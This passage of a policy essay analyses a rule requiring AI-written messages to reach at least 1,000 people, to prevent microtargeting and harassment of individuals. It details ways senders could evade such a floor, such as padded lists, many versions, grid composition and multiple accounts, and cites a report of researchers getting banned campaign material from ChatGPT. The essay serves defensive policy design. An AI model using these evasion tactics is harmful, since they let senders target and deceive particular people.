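A sender could target one person by padding the list with 999 abandoned accounts. The rule therefore has to count only distinct people who have been active recently and can receive the message, and exclude accounts the sender controls. Nobody can identify every account a sender controls, so that exclusion will never work perfectly.

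He could then replace the abandoned accounts with 999 active men and show the message only to women. To prevent this, the system has to count people after applying all filters and exclusions, and count again whenever he changes the list. A higher bid for some people can have the same effect as a filter, so any group he bids more for must also contain at least 1,000 people.

Even if 1,000 women are eligible, he could also evade the minimum by stopping the campaign as soon as his former partner has seen the ad. To prevent this, the system should hold the message until it has selected 1,000 recipients, then send it to all of them. Chrome's minimum did not require delivery to the whole group, and an ad could qualify without anyone having seen it. Delivery may take a while in online advertising, because some of the 1,000 will have left the page and the system has to wait for them to return.

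The draft also doesn't make clear whether 1,000 people must be in the audience or must receive the same message. If the minimum applies only to the audience, an AI system can write 1,000 different texts, including one meant for the former partner. The rule should therefore require each version to go to at least 1,000 people.

The rule must then specify which differences between messages matter. Parscale said Trump's 2016 campaign produced more than 50,000 ads a day, many of which differed only slightly in wording or colour. A different button colour is harmless, but an invoice number or a supplier's name can make a forged invoice convincing. A cautious rule would ignore only differences in the recipient's name, the language and the layout. It would also have to cover any page the message links to, because the sender could otherwise change that page after the count.

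#### Several messages and several accounts

Even a strict definition of a version doesn't prevent composition. Suppose a sender arranges a million people in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The first message has a different version for each row, and the second has a different version for each column. Each version goes to 1,000 people, but every person receives a unique pair of versions.

A policy could require the sender to keep the same groups for 30 days. This slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because the sender can use the rows in one month and the columns in the next. A longer period would protect people better, but a shop would then have to keep someone in its group of gardeners long after they had moved into a flat.

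A sender with two accounts could avoid the wait by using one for the rows and the other for the columns. All accounts under common control therefore have to count as one sender, which is hard to enforce without checking who owns them.

#### Reports and replies

The sender may also learn about individuals from reports on how many people clicked. These reports therefore need their own floor, plus noise and a privacy budget to limit differencing.

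So far the rule would also ban tutoring, because a good tutor explains fractions differently to each pupil. It would also stop a bank from warning one customer about a suspicious payment. The rule therefore needs an exception for messages that people have asked for or that a service they use requires, and the exception should cover only what the request or service is for. A maths tutor could adapt to a pupil's mistakes, but couldn't play on the pupil's fear of failure to sell a more expensive course. Without this limit, the exception would also allow the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested, since its users had chosen to talk to it.

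With these changes, the illustrative rule reads:

1. A sender may use an AI system to write, select or deliver a message only if at least 1,000 people will receive the same version.
2. The count includes only distinct people who have been active in the last 30 days and can receive the message. It excludes accounts that the sender controls.
3. The system counts after all filters and exclusions, and again after every change. Any group for which the sender bids more must also contain at least 1,000 people.
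4. Versions count as the same only if they and the pages they link to differ in nothing except the recipient's name, the language and the layout.
5. The system holds a message back until it has selected 1,000 people, then delivers it to all of them.
6. A sender must keep the same groups for at least 30 days. Accounts under common control count as one sender.
7. Reports to the sender must cover at least 1,000 people, include random noise and stay within a fixed privacy budget.
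8. Clauses 1 to 6 don't apply to messages that a person has asked for or that a service they use requires, provided that the messages serve only that purpose.

The man can still send 1,000 people a message that only his former partner will understand. Brian Swichkow's ad about sword swallowers and pills would have puzzled most people and frightened only his roommate. A sender can also choose the other 999 people to make a deception more convincing, as Labour staff allegedly did on a smaller scale with Jeremy Corbyn's circle. A minimum audience size can't rule out either tactic, although the first is riskier for the sender when 999 strangers can report the message.

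### Who could enforce it

Four kinds of organisation could apply parts of this rule, but none of them sees everything the rule depends on.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request and the text its model writes | Who receives the text, and what the sender does with other models |
| Application, such as an email marketing service | The recipient list, each version and when it goes out | Whether recipients are active, and what the sender does elsewhere |
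| Advertising platform | Users' activity, filters, bids and who was shown each ad | Emails and calls, and later changes to linked pages unless it checks them |
| Data holder | Queries and earlier answers | What someone does with the answers |

A model provider can recognise many suspicious requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that look for violations and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. In a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, the two models tested responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, one model responded appropriately 90% of the time and the other 94%.

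Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week violated the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. A provider can measure this because the violation is visible in the request. A request for a friendly email to a gardener looks the same whether one person or 10,000 people will receive it, so the provider can't apply a floor by reading the text. If the sender runs an open-weight model, no provider sees the request.

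The organisation that delivers the message is much better placed to count. Advertising platforms could apply most of clauses 1 to 6, since they already control targeting and delivery. Email is harder, because a sender can use several marketing services or run their own mail server. Mailbox providers such as Gmail could compare the messages arriving at different accounts, but they would have to analyse private mail for another purpose. A forged invoice would also still arrive if the provider mistook it for a real one.

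Whoever holds the response data, often the same platform, should carry out clause 7. The model provider can probably contribute most by refusing to help people evade the count, as Anthropic's policy already requires in general terms.

A promise from the sender would be a weak substitute for any of this. The EDPB advises against treating a contractual ban like a legal one when judging whether someone could identify a person. It argues that contract terms should only supplement technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. It also warns that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and recommends repeating the assessment periodically. A floor should also be reassessed periodically, because clause 2 protects people less as fake accounts become cheaper to run.

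### What the rule would cost

Small senders would lose the most. A company with a million customers could still send 1,000 versions of a message, while a restaurant in a village of 700 people couldn't use AI to write a leaflet for its neighbours. The exception for messages people have asked for would cover a florist's newsletter to 150 subscribers, but not the florist's attempts to find new customers. A lower minimum for small businesses would help, but the man in the example could register a small business to qualify for it.

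Rare diseases pose a similar problem. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 50 patients in a country of five million. To meet a floor of 1,000, a charity that wanted to tell them about a new treatment would have to include at least 950 other people, and might pay for 20 times as many ads. One advantage of the wider audience is that seeing the ad would no longer suggest that someone has the disease. Patients who had joined the charity's mailing list could still receive messages meant only for them.

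The definition of a version matters a great deal to minority communities. Clause 4 ignores language, so a city could translate a vaccination notice for 400 Somali speakers and count them with everyone else who receives it. But if a mosque wanted to invite those 400 people to a meeting about a local problem, it would have to send the same invitation to 600 others. Some of the 600 might be hostile, and a community that already faces harassment could reasonably decide not to advertise the meeting.

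### Alternatives to a floor

Requiring consent would protect the former partner more directly, because she would never agree to receive ads from the man she has blocked. It would also let the florist and the charity write to willing recipients, however few they are. But a platform often can't tell whether an advertiser really has permission, and many people accept terms without reading them. Strict consent rules can also drive services out of a market. Google and Meta announced that they would stop carrying political ads in the EU before its regulation took full effect in October 2025. Facebook's 2020 changes let people opt out of ads based on uploaded lists, which is a weaker form of choice because it protects only people who find the setting.

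Limits on purpose, such as OpenAI's ban on campaigning, can cover harmful messages of any audience size, but they are harder to enforce than a minimum size because someone has to recognise the purpose. Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* reports that researchers with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription produced campaign materials personalized for particular demographics in about five minutes, even though OpenAI already banned such materials. The test was informal and used an older system, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI enforces its current policy.

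Facebook began checking the identities of political advertisers after a Russian organisation bought ads during the 2016 election. Bonier wanted the company to go further and have staff vet both advertisers and ads. Identity checks make a harasser easier to trace and would help enforce the clause on multiple accounts. They do little against people who misuse a legitimate account, such as the Labour staff, who were presumably entitled to buy ads for their party.

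Public archives address the argument that nobody outside the target audience can see a narrowly targeted ad. Facebook's Ad Library, launched in May 2018, lets anyone search political ads, and in 2020 Facebook added the estimated size of each ad's target audience. If the library had existed during the 2017 British campaign, Corbyn's aides might have noticed that few people were seeing the ads. But an archive helps only after an ad has run and only if somebody checks it, which is difficult when a campaign produces thousands of ads a day. Archives are also a poor fit for chatbot conversations, because publishing what each user was told could expose the people the archive was meant to protect.

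Lawmakers and platforms can also forbid the use of certain kinds of data. In 2019, to settle civil rights lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender, age or ZIP code. For political ads, by contrast, Google allowed targeting only by broad categories such as sex, age and postal code, according to Truthdig's *Facebook Continues to Balk on Political Ad Limits*. Google's rule removes the rare interests that made people unique on Facebook, but the remaining attributes are quasi-identifiers and can still describe a very small group in a thinly populated area.

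The Nation Thailand's article reports that supporters of a ban on uploaded lists, and on the "lookalike" audiences derived from them, see it as the simplest remedy for narrow political targeting. Facebook's staff showed little support for it. The ban would stop an advertiser who has only a person's email address from targeting that person, whatever the minimum audience size, but it would also remove a florist's easiest way to reach her own customers through ads.
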